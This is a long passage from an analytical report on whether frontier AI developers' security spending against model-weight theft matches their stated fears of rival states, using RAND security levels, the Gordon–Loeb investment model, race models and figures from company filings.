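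The technical outlook has also improved since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can use proven technologies to build centres that protect models from advanced states. Developers can therefore no longer claim that nobody knows how to protect a running model from a capable state. RAND recommends these centres for national security and emergencies. They are designed for inference, which means running trained models, and protecting a model to a similar degree during training is a separate problem.

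Official standards may follow. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), describes the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security, and makes some basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security centres.

### What the levels cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SL3 or SL4 would cost a developer. RAND's 2024 study says cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but it gives no sums. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any level slows research either, and Aschenbrenner's figure of 10% for a precaution was only an illustration.

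Nevo says that full-scale centres for SL5 would take "tens of billions" of dollars, a rough figure for a national programme rather than for one company. It presumably includes the computing facilities themselves, much of which the industry would want anyway. The added cost of the security could be far smaller, but Nevo does not separate it out. IAPS reports that data centre operators in the United States plan to invest hundreds of billions a year. A programme on Nevo's scale would be expensive, but the industry already handles projects of that size.

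Estimates of time are a little better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can probably start on level 3 now. They say several level 4 measures need significant lead time, though they give no number, and the facilities for level 5 can take years. Nevo's sprint would last two to three years. The task force allowed itself three to four years from its founding to its target of 2028 or 2029. The six months it allows for switching on SL5 begin only after the slow work is finished, so they don't indicate how long a developer starting from scratch would need.

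In RAND's first study, the most controversial measures were the SL4 and SL5 ones that experts expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. The second study found that people who wanted strong security and people who focused on its burdens mostly agreed about both the burdens and the need. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the burdens. Specialists from traditional cybersecurity were also more likely to question soundproof rooms and shielding, which people from the intelligence world mostly considered essential for defending against states.

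A developer that says its technology will decide the global balance of power can hardly argue that its secrets aren't worth much. It may still argue that the security needed to protect them is unaffordable or would make it lose the race.

### Which level each fear calls for

The scale shows which measures should stop each kind of thief, but RAND does not say which kind a given company should prepare for. An evaluator can work that out from the developer's own statements.

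| Stated fear | What a statement of it might say | Level it calls for | What to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or ordinary corporate spying | Thieves or competitors may copy our work | SL3 | Weights and secrets, with secrets first if the competitor can train its own models |
| A state's routine espionage | Foreign intelligence services are trying to steal from us | SL4 | Weights, and secrets too if the state's companies have the chips to use them |
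| A state's top-priority operation | A hostile state is racing us for a technology that will decide who dominates | SL5 | The most capable weights and the methods behind them |

These levels apply to particular models and methods, not to everything a company owns. An old chatbot doesn't need SL5, and a developer that releases a model's weights publicly no longer has any reason to protect them from theft. The fear that a competitor will be careless requires only ordinary commercial security.

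The hardest choice is between SL4 and SL5, because it depends on how badly a state wants the model. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A firm with some useful software could reasonably expect to be one of the hundred or so targets. But if AI really will decide the contest between America and China, the best models are surely among the few top priorities.

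The statements on record imply different levels of security. Anthropic's prospectus mentions state-sponsored espionage, a threat that requires SL4. Its May 2026 paper attaches so much importance to a lead in 2028 that the company would need SL5 by then, at least for its most capable models. Altman's 2024 article on democratic and authoritarian futures also points to SL5, but without a deadline. The article by Hassabis and Manyika names no country and cannot by itself justify anything above SL3. Zuckerberg's letter does not imply any particular level.

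The doubts about whether China is racing for AGI are a fair argument for stopping at SL4, since Beijing might not spend $1 billion on stealing a model. But a company that tells Congress that China is racing can't use that argument.

SL4 is also a bare minimum for anyone who fears a state. RAND defines it as likely to stop most routine operations, and a determined agency can try again. If a developer's defences had a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts, there would be a 40% chance that at least one succeeded.

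### When the work must start

A developer whose fear is about 2028 does not need SL5 today, but it does need to start building early enough to have it by then. The latest start date is the date the developer expects to need the protection, minus the time it takes to build.

OpenAI is a good example because it has published a date. Thiergart and colleagues treat a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. OpenAI's current target is March 2028. On Nevo's lead time of two to three years, OpenAI had to start work on SL5 between March 2025 and March 2026 to be ready by then. If it began only now, in December 2026, it would be ready between December 2028 and December 2029, 9 to 21 months late.

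The answer depends heavily on the forecast. A developer that expected the same milestone in March 2035 could wait until 2032 without contradicting itself. The lead time is also uncertain, because Nevo's figure assumes a coordinated national effort and a company working alone would probably take longer.

It is fair to blame a developer for not acting on a forecast only after it has stated the forecast or can be shown to have believed it. If a company announces in late 2025 that it expects automated researchers in 2028, most of its time to reach SL5 has already passed, even if it is sincere. Its actions in the months after the announcement would then be better evidence of its motives than whether it missed SL5 in March 2028.

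Developers are also some way from SL5. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most of them were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. RAND generally advises completing one level before investing in the next, but adds that an organisation with only a few years to move up several levels may need to begin the slowest parts of the higher ones in parallel. For a developer in OpenAI's position, the evidence to look for in 2026 is building plans that include shielding, security requirements sent to chipmakers, and a vetting programme that has already begun screening people. If all of that were in place, the task force's six months would apply, and OpenAI could wait until September 2027 to make the final decision to switch on SL5.

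## Predicting what a sincere developer would spend

A developer whose stated fears imply that it needs SL5 by 2028 could be sincere and still not be willing to pay whatever SL5 costs. Every company leaves some risks uncovered, because at some point another dollar spent on protection prevents less than a dollar of loss. To predict spending fairly, an evaluator has to estimate where that point falls for a developer that believes its stated fears, and allow for honest reasons the developer might have to stop earlier.

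### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should add to the protection it already has for one set of information. Their model uses four quantities:

- L is the loss a theft would cause, multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one.
- v is the probability that an attempt would succeed if the company spent nothing more.
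- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

They assume that each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. Spending z reduces the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. To find that point one needs a formula for S. A simple one that Gordon and Loeb allow is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how well the money works. The first 1/α of spending halves the risk. Differentiating the net benefit with respect to z and setting the result to zero gives

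αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, and so z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

No developer seems to have published the figures this formula needs, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose that the theft of a developer's best model would cost the company $50 billion, that a thief is certain to try and has a 20% chance of succeeding, and that α is 1 per $100 million. Then αvL is 100, its square root is 10, and the best amount to spend is $900 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 2%.

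The first $100 million lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, which reduces the expected loss by $5 billion. The ninth $100 million reduces it by about $111 million. A tenth would reduce it by only $91 million, less than it would cost, so the company reasonably stops at $900 million, though it still has a one in fifty chance of losing $50 billion.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of formulas they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing more. Here that limit is about $3.7 billion. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou's plain-language guide to the model, says mathematicians have since shown that the limit also holds for many other formulas.

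This rule doesn't always hold, though. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a formula that satisfies all the original assumptions and makes it worth spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness brings the figure close to 100%. This happens when each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before, until the threat is nearly gone. Nobody knows whether an AI developer's defences behave like that. An evaluator who finds a developer spending 5% of its expected loss can't judge whether that is too little without some idea of how much risk the next dollar would remove.

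Two other features of the model probably make its answers too low for this purpose. Gordon and Loeb fix the chance of an attack in advance, but a real spy agency chooses its targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a rational defender may spend as much as the whole potential loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a company is indifferent to risk, so it treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. A company that dreads a catastrophe should spend more than the formula gives, and Gordon and Loeb say the model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses.

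The model can be useful all the same, because it shows which way the answer moves when a developer's beliefs change.

### Harm that falls on other people

The $50 billion covered only the developer's own loss. If a hostile state used the stolen model for cyberattacks or repression, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality. If it came to $450 billion, the total loss would be $500 billion, the best amount to spend would rise to about $3.1 billion, and the remaining risk would fall to about 0.6%.

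A tenfold increase in the loss therefore calls for about 3.4 times the spending. The extra spending is well worthwhile for the public. If the developer stops at $900 million, the expected harm to everyone is $10 billion, and another $2.2 billion of spending would reduce that to about $3.2 billion. But the developer would pay all of the extra $2.2 billion and receive only a tenth of the benefit, because it bears only a tenth of the loss.

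In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added this gap to the model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that the extension replaces the company's private loss with the total social loss, which is the private loss plus the cost to others. In the example this raises the ceiling from $3.7 billion to about $37 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers has applied the same reasoning to ordinary companies. Its report *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities may lead the private sector to a "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about AI, observing that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

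A self-interested firm will thus underspend against a public danger even if it fully believes in it. Low spending therefore doesn't show that a developer is insincere, as the accusation assumes. A developer could be sure that theft would cost the world $500 billion and still spend only $900 million on security.

However, developers that cite the danger from China usually say they are protecting the public or democracy, not just their shareholders. A developer that spends as if only its own $50 billion mattered may believe what it says about the danger, but it isn't acting on the motive it claims.

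The other inputs matter as much as the size of the loss:

| Case | Loss (L) | First sum that halves the risk (1/α) | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss | $50bn | $100m | $900m | 2% |
| Everyone's loss | $500bn | $100m | $3.1bn | 0.6% |
| Developer's own loss, ageing model | $5bn | $100m | $216m | 6.3% |
| Developer's own loss, very strong thief | $50bn | $10bn | Nothing | 20% |
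| Everyone's loss, very strong thief | $500bn | $10bn | $21.6bn | 6.3% |

The two rows with a very strong thief, where halving the risk costs $10 billion, are the most surprising. A developer that counts only its own loss gains nothing by adding to its existing protection, while one that counts everyone's losses would spend $21.6 billion.

A sincere developer may also spend little on the things that are easiest to steal. In the second family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, extremely exposed information isn't worth protecting, because a modest sum hardly lowers the risk. They give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its businesses, where so many people hear about the sale that monitoring them all would cost too much. Some algorithmic secrets may be like this. If thousands of employees already know a method, a sincere developer might reasonably stop protecting it and guard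 the next one, which it would have to keep to a smaller group from the start.

### Falling behind competitors

Strong security may hurt a developer more by slowing its work than by the money it requires. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI developers, argues that SL5 would slow development and make any company that adopted it alone less competitive, and concludes that strong security requires coordination.

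A model of an AI race shows why a sincere fear might even make the problem worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams, each with a capability c, that each choose a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

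Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its precautions to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up's payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The most precaution the leader can afford is therefore

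s = Δ/e

or full precaution, if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.5. If enmity rises to 1, precaution falls to 0.4.

This directly conflicts with premise 3, that a sincere developer will guard hard against theft. If strong security slows development, as other precautions do, then a developer may spend less on it the more it fears its rival.

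But unlike other precautions, security protects the developer's lead. Armstrong and colleagues do not model theft, but we can use their formula to calculate its effect. If a theft cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, with enmity still at 0.8, the leader's precaution would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. A theft could also bring a new team into the race. In the version of the model where nobody knows anyone's capability, precaution is inversely proportional to the number of teams, so going from two teams to five reduces precaution by 60%. A developer that understood its race this way would accept some delay to keep its secrets if it expected to lose more ground from theft than from the delay.

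A developer acting alone still faces the commons problem that Situational Awareness describes, and China may instead steal from an American competitor that skipped the precautions.

More recent models support both sides of this argument. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because rivals only partly slow down in response. In Gan's illustrative figures, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule. With competition that intense, almost any delay would look unacceptable to a lab.

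Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about two profit-seeking firms that can watch each other. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk holding back is stable but racing by both no longer is. So the more dangerous a developer says the technology is, the harder it is to argue that competition leaves no room for caution. Both papers are about speed in general, so they bear on security only where it slows developers down. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which good security helps them do.

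*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. They were playing a game rather than running companies, but the result suggests that a developer in the lead has a weaker excuse for unsafe development than one trying to catch up.

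If competition is the real obstacle to better security, a developer should still take every measure that doesn't slow it down. It should also press for a security rule that binds its competitors, since a common rule would remove its reason for holding back. Outsiders can check whether it does both. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies state what security they would adopt if they had no competitors, and admit publicly when they fall short of it. A developer that blamed competition for its weak security but never asked for a common standard would be hard to believe. Developers can evidently coordinate on some things, since Gan reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026.

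Several developers' safety frameworks already let them relax safeguards if a competitor does. These clauses fit this explanation, but they would also suit a company that wanted an excuse to relax its safeguards.

### A thief no company can stop

Developers may be unable to keep out the most capable states. *Situational Awareness* cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if this were its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. Even a government project might fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and argues that perfect security is impossible.

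This is a good reason for a company not to have SL5. In the table above, a self-interested developer facing a very strong thief likewise adds nothing to its defences.

Security below SL5 is still worth having. A state has many ways in, and it will use an easy one if the developer leaves it open. Situational Awareness argues that China has probably not yet committed its most extreme methods to AI, so developers only have to stay ahead of the effort it is currently making. Security that only delays a theft is also useful, because if a lead of months decides the race, a year's delay may be nearly as good as preventing the theft.

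This explanation also weakens the race argument. If China can steal whatever an American developer builds, building it sooner means China gets it sooner. Speed would still help somewhat, because China would need chips to run a stolen model and America has more of them. But a developer can't consistently hold that theft is inevitable and that its own breakthroughs will give it a lasting lead over China.

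A developer that sincerely believes only a government could stop such a thief will ask the government for help with security, not just for chip controls and building permits. It will let officials test its defences. It will also disclose which attackers it can't stop, because customers and policymakers would otherwise rely on protection that doesn't exist.

### Models that soon go out of date

A developer may care about theft and still see little point in guarding its current model. Situational Awareness largely accepts this. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the methods behind it, and that the weights that really mattered were still to come. In the invented example, if ageing cuts the loss from a theft to a tenth, the best amount to spend on security drops from $900 million to $216 million.

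Some of the work may also get cheaper. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up certain kinds of security work before developers need SL5, so a sensible developer might leave those for later and start with the work that AI won't speed up much.

The value of weights doesn't fall steadily, though. Aschenbrenner's greatest worry about theft in Situational Awareness is that China will steal a model that can do AI research just before such models begin to improve themselves rapidly. Even if China were far behind, it could then use the model to automate its own research, and the American lead would disappear. On this view, the loss from theft jumps at a time nobody can predict exactly. A developer that waits for the jump will be too late, because it can't install the strongest defences at short notice.

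The explanation also doesn't cover methods. Aschenbrenner argued that developers were working out the key breakthroughs for AGI at the time, so they needed to protect those breakthroughs years before they needed to protect the weights. A rival can build on stolen methods until they go out of date.

A developer that guards its current weights lightly because they will soon be outdated should still protect its unpublished methods more strictly than old weights. It should also be doing the slow preparatory work needed to secure future models. If it treats its methods casually too, the short life of its weights does not explain its light security. Nor does it explain light security for a model that the developer itself calls too dangerous to release, since stealing that model would cause harm at once.

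### Security that outsiders can't see

The apparent shortfall may not be real. A company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them, since a description would help a thief plan and might show the thief what the company values most.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a related problem, in which a lab that publishes a verified warning about a dangerous capability also hints at its own progress, and its competitor may respond by investing sooner. More advanced labs in the model have more to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Announcements about security could work the same way, since a developer that suddenly put armed guards around one building would show spy agencies where to look.

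Developers may keep quiet in this way whether their security is superb or poor, and AI Lab Watch adds that a company can't easily prove its security level even if it wants to. An evaluator who hears nothing should therefore hardly change their mind about a developer's security.

But a developer can avoid much of the difficulty by letting a trusted outsider inspect its defences. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes a rival speed up. For security, the equivalent is an auditor or government agency that publishes only its verdict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that buyers and regulators can't reward good governance because it is hard to observe from outside, and that audits and certification help because they are hard to fake.

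Secret defences should also leave traces, because a company has to pay for guards, engineers and secure rooms. If a developer claims to have such defences but its hiring, purchases and auditors give no sign of them, the claim is less likely to be true. Secrecy can't explain away a weakness that outsiders have seen, such as a former employee taking files when a basic control would have prevented it.

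### Rivals who don't need to steal

A developer may fear a rival mainly for what the rival will build with its own people and chips. Astral Codex Ten, for example, divides the AI race into chips, models and applications, and expects China to be strongest in applications, such as factories, drones and robots. China might then come out ahead with slightly worse models because it put them to better use, and stronger security on American servers would not prevent that.

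According to Astral Codex Ten, China plans to smuggle in chips and steal American advances, which would keep its models one to two years behind instead of a "disastrous" four to five. If that is right, smuggling and theft together would shorten China's lag by about three years. The essay therefore recommends protecting American secrets as well as the lead in chips.

This is the only explanation that lets a developer skip nearly all special spending on security and still be consistent. If it applies, an evaluator should expect the developer to put its effort into chip controls or safety laws, and not to complain to Congress about stolen technology. A developer that has named theft as one of its fears can't later use this explanation.

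### How much a shortfall proves

All these explanations affect how often a sincere developer would have weak security anyway. Preparing for SL5, for example with shielded buildings and specially vetted staff, is expensive, may slow research and might not stop the most capable states, so even a sincere developer might be badly prepared. In the invented figures used to illustrate the last step of the test, 60% of sincere developers would be badly prepared, compared with 90% of insincere ones. Finding that a developer is badly prepared would then lower the probability that it is sincere only from 50% to 40%, even though the finding may seem damning.

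The result is very different for a control that costs little and barely slows research, such as requiring a second person to approve any copying of the weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of sincere developers lack this control, through oversight or bad management, and 50% of insincere ones do. Among 100 sincere and 100 insincere developers, 60 would lack it, and only 10 of those would be sincere. Learning that a developer lacks the control would therefore lower the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 17%.

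| What the evaluator finds | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak SL5 preparation | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Strong SL5 preparation | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Cheap control missing | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Cheap control in place | 90% | 50% | 64% |

A missing cheap control is strong evidence because the innocent explanations don't account for it. Adding the control takes almost no time, so competitors gain nothing. Nobody expects it to stop a top state by itself. If it protects unpublished methods, it matters today. The gap between private and public losses doesn't explain its absence either, because even a purely selfish company would want it. In the worked example, the first $100 million saved the developer fifty times its cost. A company would turn that down only if it thought the loss from theft was very small. Under the same formula,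 the best level of spending is zero when the developer estimates its own loss at $500 million or less. A company that privately believed this could hardly be sincere in telling the public that theft would change the balance of power.

Finding a cheap control in place is only mildly reassuring, since many companies would have it for ordinary commercial reasons. Its absence is more informative. The absence of expensive measures proves little, but their presence raises the chance of sincerity to 80%, because an insincere company would rarely pay for them. Most developers are probably nowhere near SL5, so evaluators will seldom find such measures yet, and cheap controls are the best test of sincerity for now.

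Among cheap controls, the most useful to check are those that matter mainly against the rival the developer has named. Almost any company would require multifactor login to keep out criminals. Sending chipmakers a list of security requirements for future AI chips also costs little, but a company worried only about criminals would have no reason to send one. A developer that warns about Chinese espionage but hasn't sent such a list is harder to excuse.

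The final estimate also depends on the initial one. Someone who was 80% confident that a developer was sincere should drop to about 73% on finding weak SL5 preparation, and to about 44% on finding that a cheap control was missing.

When several cheap controls are missing, the evaluator shouldn't simply multiply their effects, because the failures usually aren't independent. If they were, two of them would lower the chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to about 4%. But one overworked security chief, or one founder who hates rules, could account for a dozen missing controls at a company whose leaders really are afraid of China. The evaluator should find out who turned each control down and why. If the leaders never heard about the problem, the missing control is better evidence about their management than about their fears. If they heard about it, understood that the fix was cheap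 and still refused, the case against their sincerity is much stronger.

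## Measuring spending and staffing from public records

No AI developer appears to publish what it spends on security, and American law doesn't require it. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work, but not how much they spend. Company accounts group costs under broad headings such as research or administration, so security engineers' pay, security software and guards end up under different headings.

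Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta already file such reports, and Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, should file its first in 2027. OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus confidentially. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that SpaceX had over 22,000 employees in March. Many of these employees build rockets and satellites, so readers could learn little about who guards xAI's weights even from a company-wide security figure.

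An evaluator therefore has to use substitutes, and most of them measure something slightly different from protection against theft.

### What Anthropic's filing offers for scale

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows, by Mowshowitz's reading, that the company had raised about $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models). Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways cover cash, profit and compute but include no figure for security.

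Anthropic amended the filing a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, though the October filing had planned for existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

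These figures weaken the excuse that a developer like Anthropic can't afford strong security. If Nevo's "tens of billions" for a national SL5 programme meant $30 billion, and Anthropic paid all of it, the bill would be about 3% of its commitments for compute. Its cash isn't spare, however, because it would cover only about 15% of those commitments, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. To pay for the security, it would have to buy somewhat less compute or raise more money, so it would be trading off security against speed.

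The filing also shows that Anthropic paid extra for compute, presumably because it didn't want to wait. Rijo reports that the third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic said the short-term compute cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. An evaluator should look for a comparable decision about security, such as paying more for a better-protected data centre or waiting longer for one. Contracts and building plans might show such a decision even if the accounts don't.

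### The share of staff who work on security

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is mainly meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expects the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security and security-adjacent tasks. The October 2024 version of the policy gave the same estimate. In a May 2024 post, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that about 8% of its employees already worked in security-adjacent areas.

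Disclosing the share of staff in "security-adjacent" work was unusually open, and the figure is better evidence than a general promise to invest in security. But it is easy to read too much into it, because the term could cover someone who guards the model weights, someone who catches customers misusing the product, or an engineer who spends part of the week on login systems. A company could also raise the share by relabelling people.

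The estimate is also for the ASL-3 standard, from which Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it. But its May 2026 paper on China describes a rivalry that calls for SL5. If 10% of Anthropic's staff now worked on security, the company would have met its own estimate for the lower standard and could still fall far short of what its fear of China requires.

Percentages can also mislead when a company is growing fast. A developer with 1,000 employees and 8% of them in security has 80 security staff. If it grows to 5,000 employees and the share falls to 5%, it has 250. Whether its security has improved depends on how much more it has to guard, since doubling the number of customers need not double the number of places where the weights are stored. The trend would be much easier to judge if developers published both the number and the share each year, using the same definition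 of security staff.

### Job advertisements and bug bounties

Job advertisements show where a company wants to expand, and anyone can save a dated copy. An evaluator can learn more from their wording than from their number. For example, an advertisement for someone to design shielded rooms, or to agree on security requirements with chipmakers, would be good evidence of preparation for SL5, while one for someone to help customers pass security audits would mostly be evidence of sales to large companies.

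Counting job advertisements can hint at whether security's share of a developer's staff is rising or falling. If 8% of staff work on security but only 4% of vacancies are for security work, the security team is probably growing more slowly than the company. But one advertisement may cover ten posts, a sudden increase in advertisements may follow mass resignations, and a careful company may fill its most sensitive posts without advertising them. Vacancies also represent protection that the company wants but doesn't yet have.

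Many developers offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, but the flaws aren't always the kind a thief would use to steal a model. Anthropic lists its bounty for universal jailbreaks under its rules for deployment rather than security. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on almost any subject, so the bounty protects the public from misuse of the model but does nothing to stop someone from copying it.

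OpenAI's bounty is more relevant because it covers flaws in the company's systems. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. That is ten times what RAND's SL2 attacker spends on a whole operation, but one hundredth of what an SL4 attacker spends. Later that year Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for the sort of attack that spyware makers use. Apple has to worry about well-funded buyers of secret iPhone flaws, and a developer that fears spy agencies faces much the same people.

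A developer pays nothing for advertising a high maximum reward until somebody claims it, so outsiders can learn little about spending from the maximum. A high maximum could still be a good signal of the developer's confidence in its security. Suppose a developer offered $10 million to any approved tester who could copy a dummy file stored exactly as its best weights are. A developer with weak defences would be reluctant to make this offer because it would expect to pay soon, whereas one with strong defences would expect to pay rarely. The test would still leave out bribery and blackmail.

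### Grants and purchases of security firms

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 technology partners early access to find and fix flaws in their software. According to AllMind's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million to help secure open-source software.

Almost all of this spending protects other people from the danger that someone will use AI to attack the world's software. It may be money very well spent, but it is a poor measure of how hard Anthropic guards Mythos. Anthropic does get some indirect benefit, since some of the flaws Mythos found were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most data centres use. Credits also cost a company less than their face value, because it prices them at what a customer would pay rather than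 what the computing costs.

Buying a security company is even harder to interpret. In March 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, whose products help businesses find weaknesses in their cloud systems. Wiz earns revenue from customers, so counting its price as spending on Google's own security would make Google look misleadingly far ahead of every other developer. Some of Wiz's tools and engineers may help to protect Gemini, Google's family of models, but an evaluator would need evidence of that before counting them.

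### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose Anthropic spends $1 billion a year on security. That figure is invented, but the others in this table come from the filing or the share sale.

| Compared with | Amount | Security as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at the third-quarter rate | $67.8bn a year | 1.5% |
| Compute commitments, spread evenly over 20 years | $44.8bn a year | 2.2% |
| All compute commitments together | $895.4bn | 0.11% |
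| Cash in hand in October | $131bn | 0.8% |
| Value of the company at the share sale | $1.5tn | 0.07% |

The security budget is a 45th of revenue and a 1,500th of the total for compute. A company's press office would cite the first share, and a critic would probably cite the second, which mistakenly compares one year of security spending with two decades of spending on chips. Dividing the compute total evenly over 20 years makes the share twenty times larger, about a 75th. The even split is only a simplification, as Anthropic may well spend much of the money early.

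Security spending as a share of revenue is useful for comparing a developer with companies in other industries, but less useful for comparing developers with each other, because some of them earn very little from AI so far. Huxiu reports that SpaceX's AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects. Any security budget would be more than nine times larger as a share of that revenue than as a share of that capital spending.

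To judge whether a developer is putting speed ahead of its fear of rivals, an evaluator does better to compare its security spending with its spending on compute, or on research as a whole. The same executives decide on both, and money spent on chips could have gone to guards. Research spending at these companies also includes a great deal of compute. But security spending doesn't have to grow in proportion to either. A developer that doubles the number of chips in a well-guarded building may need hardly any more guards, so a fall in security's share doesn't necessarily mean the developer is neglecting it.

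The security budget should be judged against the value of the asset it protects. A theft of the weights wouldn't erase all of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, since the company would still have its model, staff and customers. If a theft would cost it a tenth of that value, or $150 billion, then spending $1 billion a year pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of theft by at least two-thirds of a percentage point. Insurance is unlikely to cover the worst outcomes for the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

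The hypothetical $1 billion in security spending is slightly more than the $900 million that suited a self-interested developer in the earlier worked example, but about a third of the $3.1 billion that suited a developer counting everyone's losses. An evaluator who reported only that the company spent "1.5% of revenue" would miss the second comparison, which matters more for a developer that says it is protecting democracy.

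### Banks, defence contractors and ordinary companies

Surveys give an idea of what cybersecurity spending looks like at companies that nobody expects to decide the balance of power. A 2020 survey by the consultancy Deloitte and FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, found that financial institutions spent an average of about 0.5% of revenue on cybersecurity, or about 11% of their information technology (IT) budgets. A 2024 survey of security chiefs across many industries, by IANS Research and the recruitment firm Artico Search, found about 0.7% of revenue and 13% of IT budgets. Firms chose whether to answer, so the averages are rough.

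At those rates, a company with Anthropic's revenue would spend about $325 million to $470 million a year on security. That is a reasonable estimate for a developer with the security concerns of an ordinary business. A developer that warned Congress about Chinese espionage but spent no more than this would need a good explanation.

Benchmarks that give security spending as a share of the IT budget apply much less well to AI developers. A bank's IT budget covers its computers, networks and software, but an AI developer also uses computers to make its product. Counting all of Anthropic's compute as IT would imply security spending of about $5 billion a year, even with the compute spending spread evenly over 20 years. Counting only laptops and office software would give a tiny fraction of that.

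The share of staff working on security can be just as misleading. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 people working on it. That was about 0.5% of its revenue and 1.2% of its employees. A hypothetical AI developer with 5,000 employees, 10% of them in security at a cost of $1 million each, would have eight times JPMorgan's share of staff on security. But if it had Anthropic's revenue, the $500 million would be about 0.7% of revenue, only slightly above the bank's figure. AI developers earn so much per employee that even a large security team can cost a small share of revenue.

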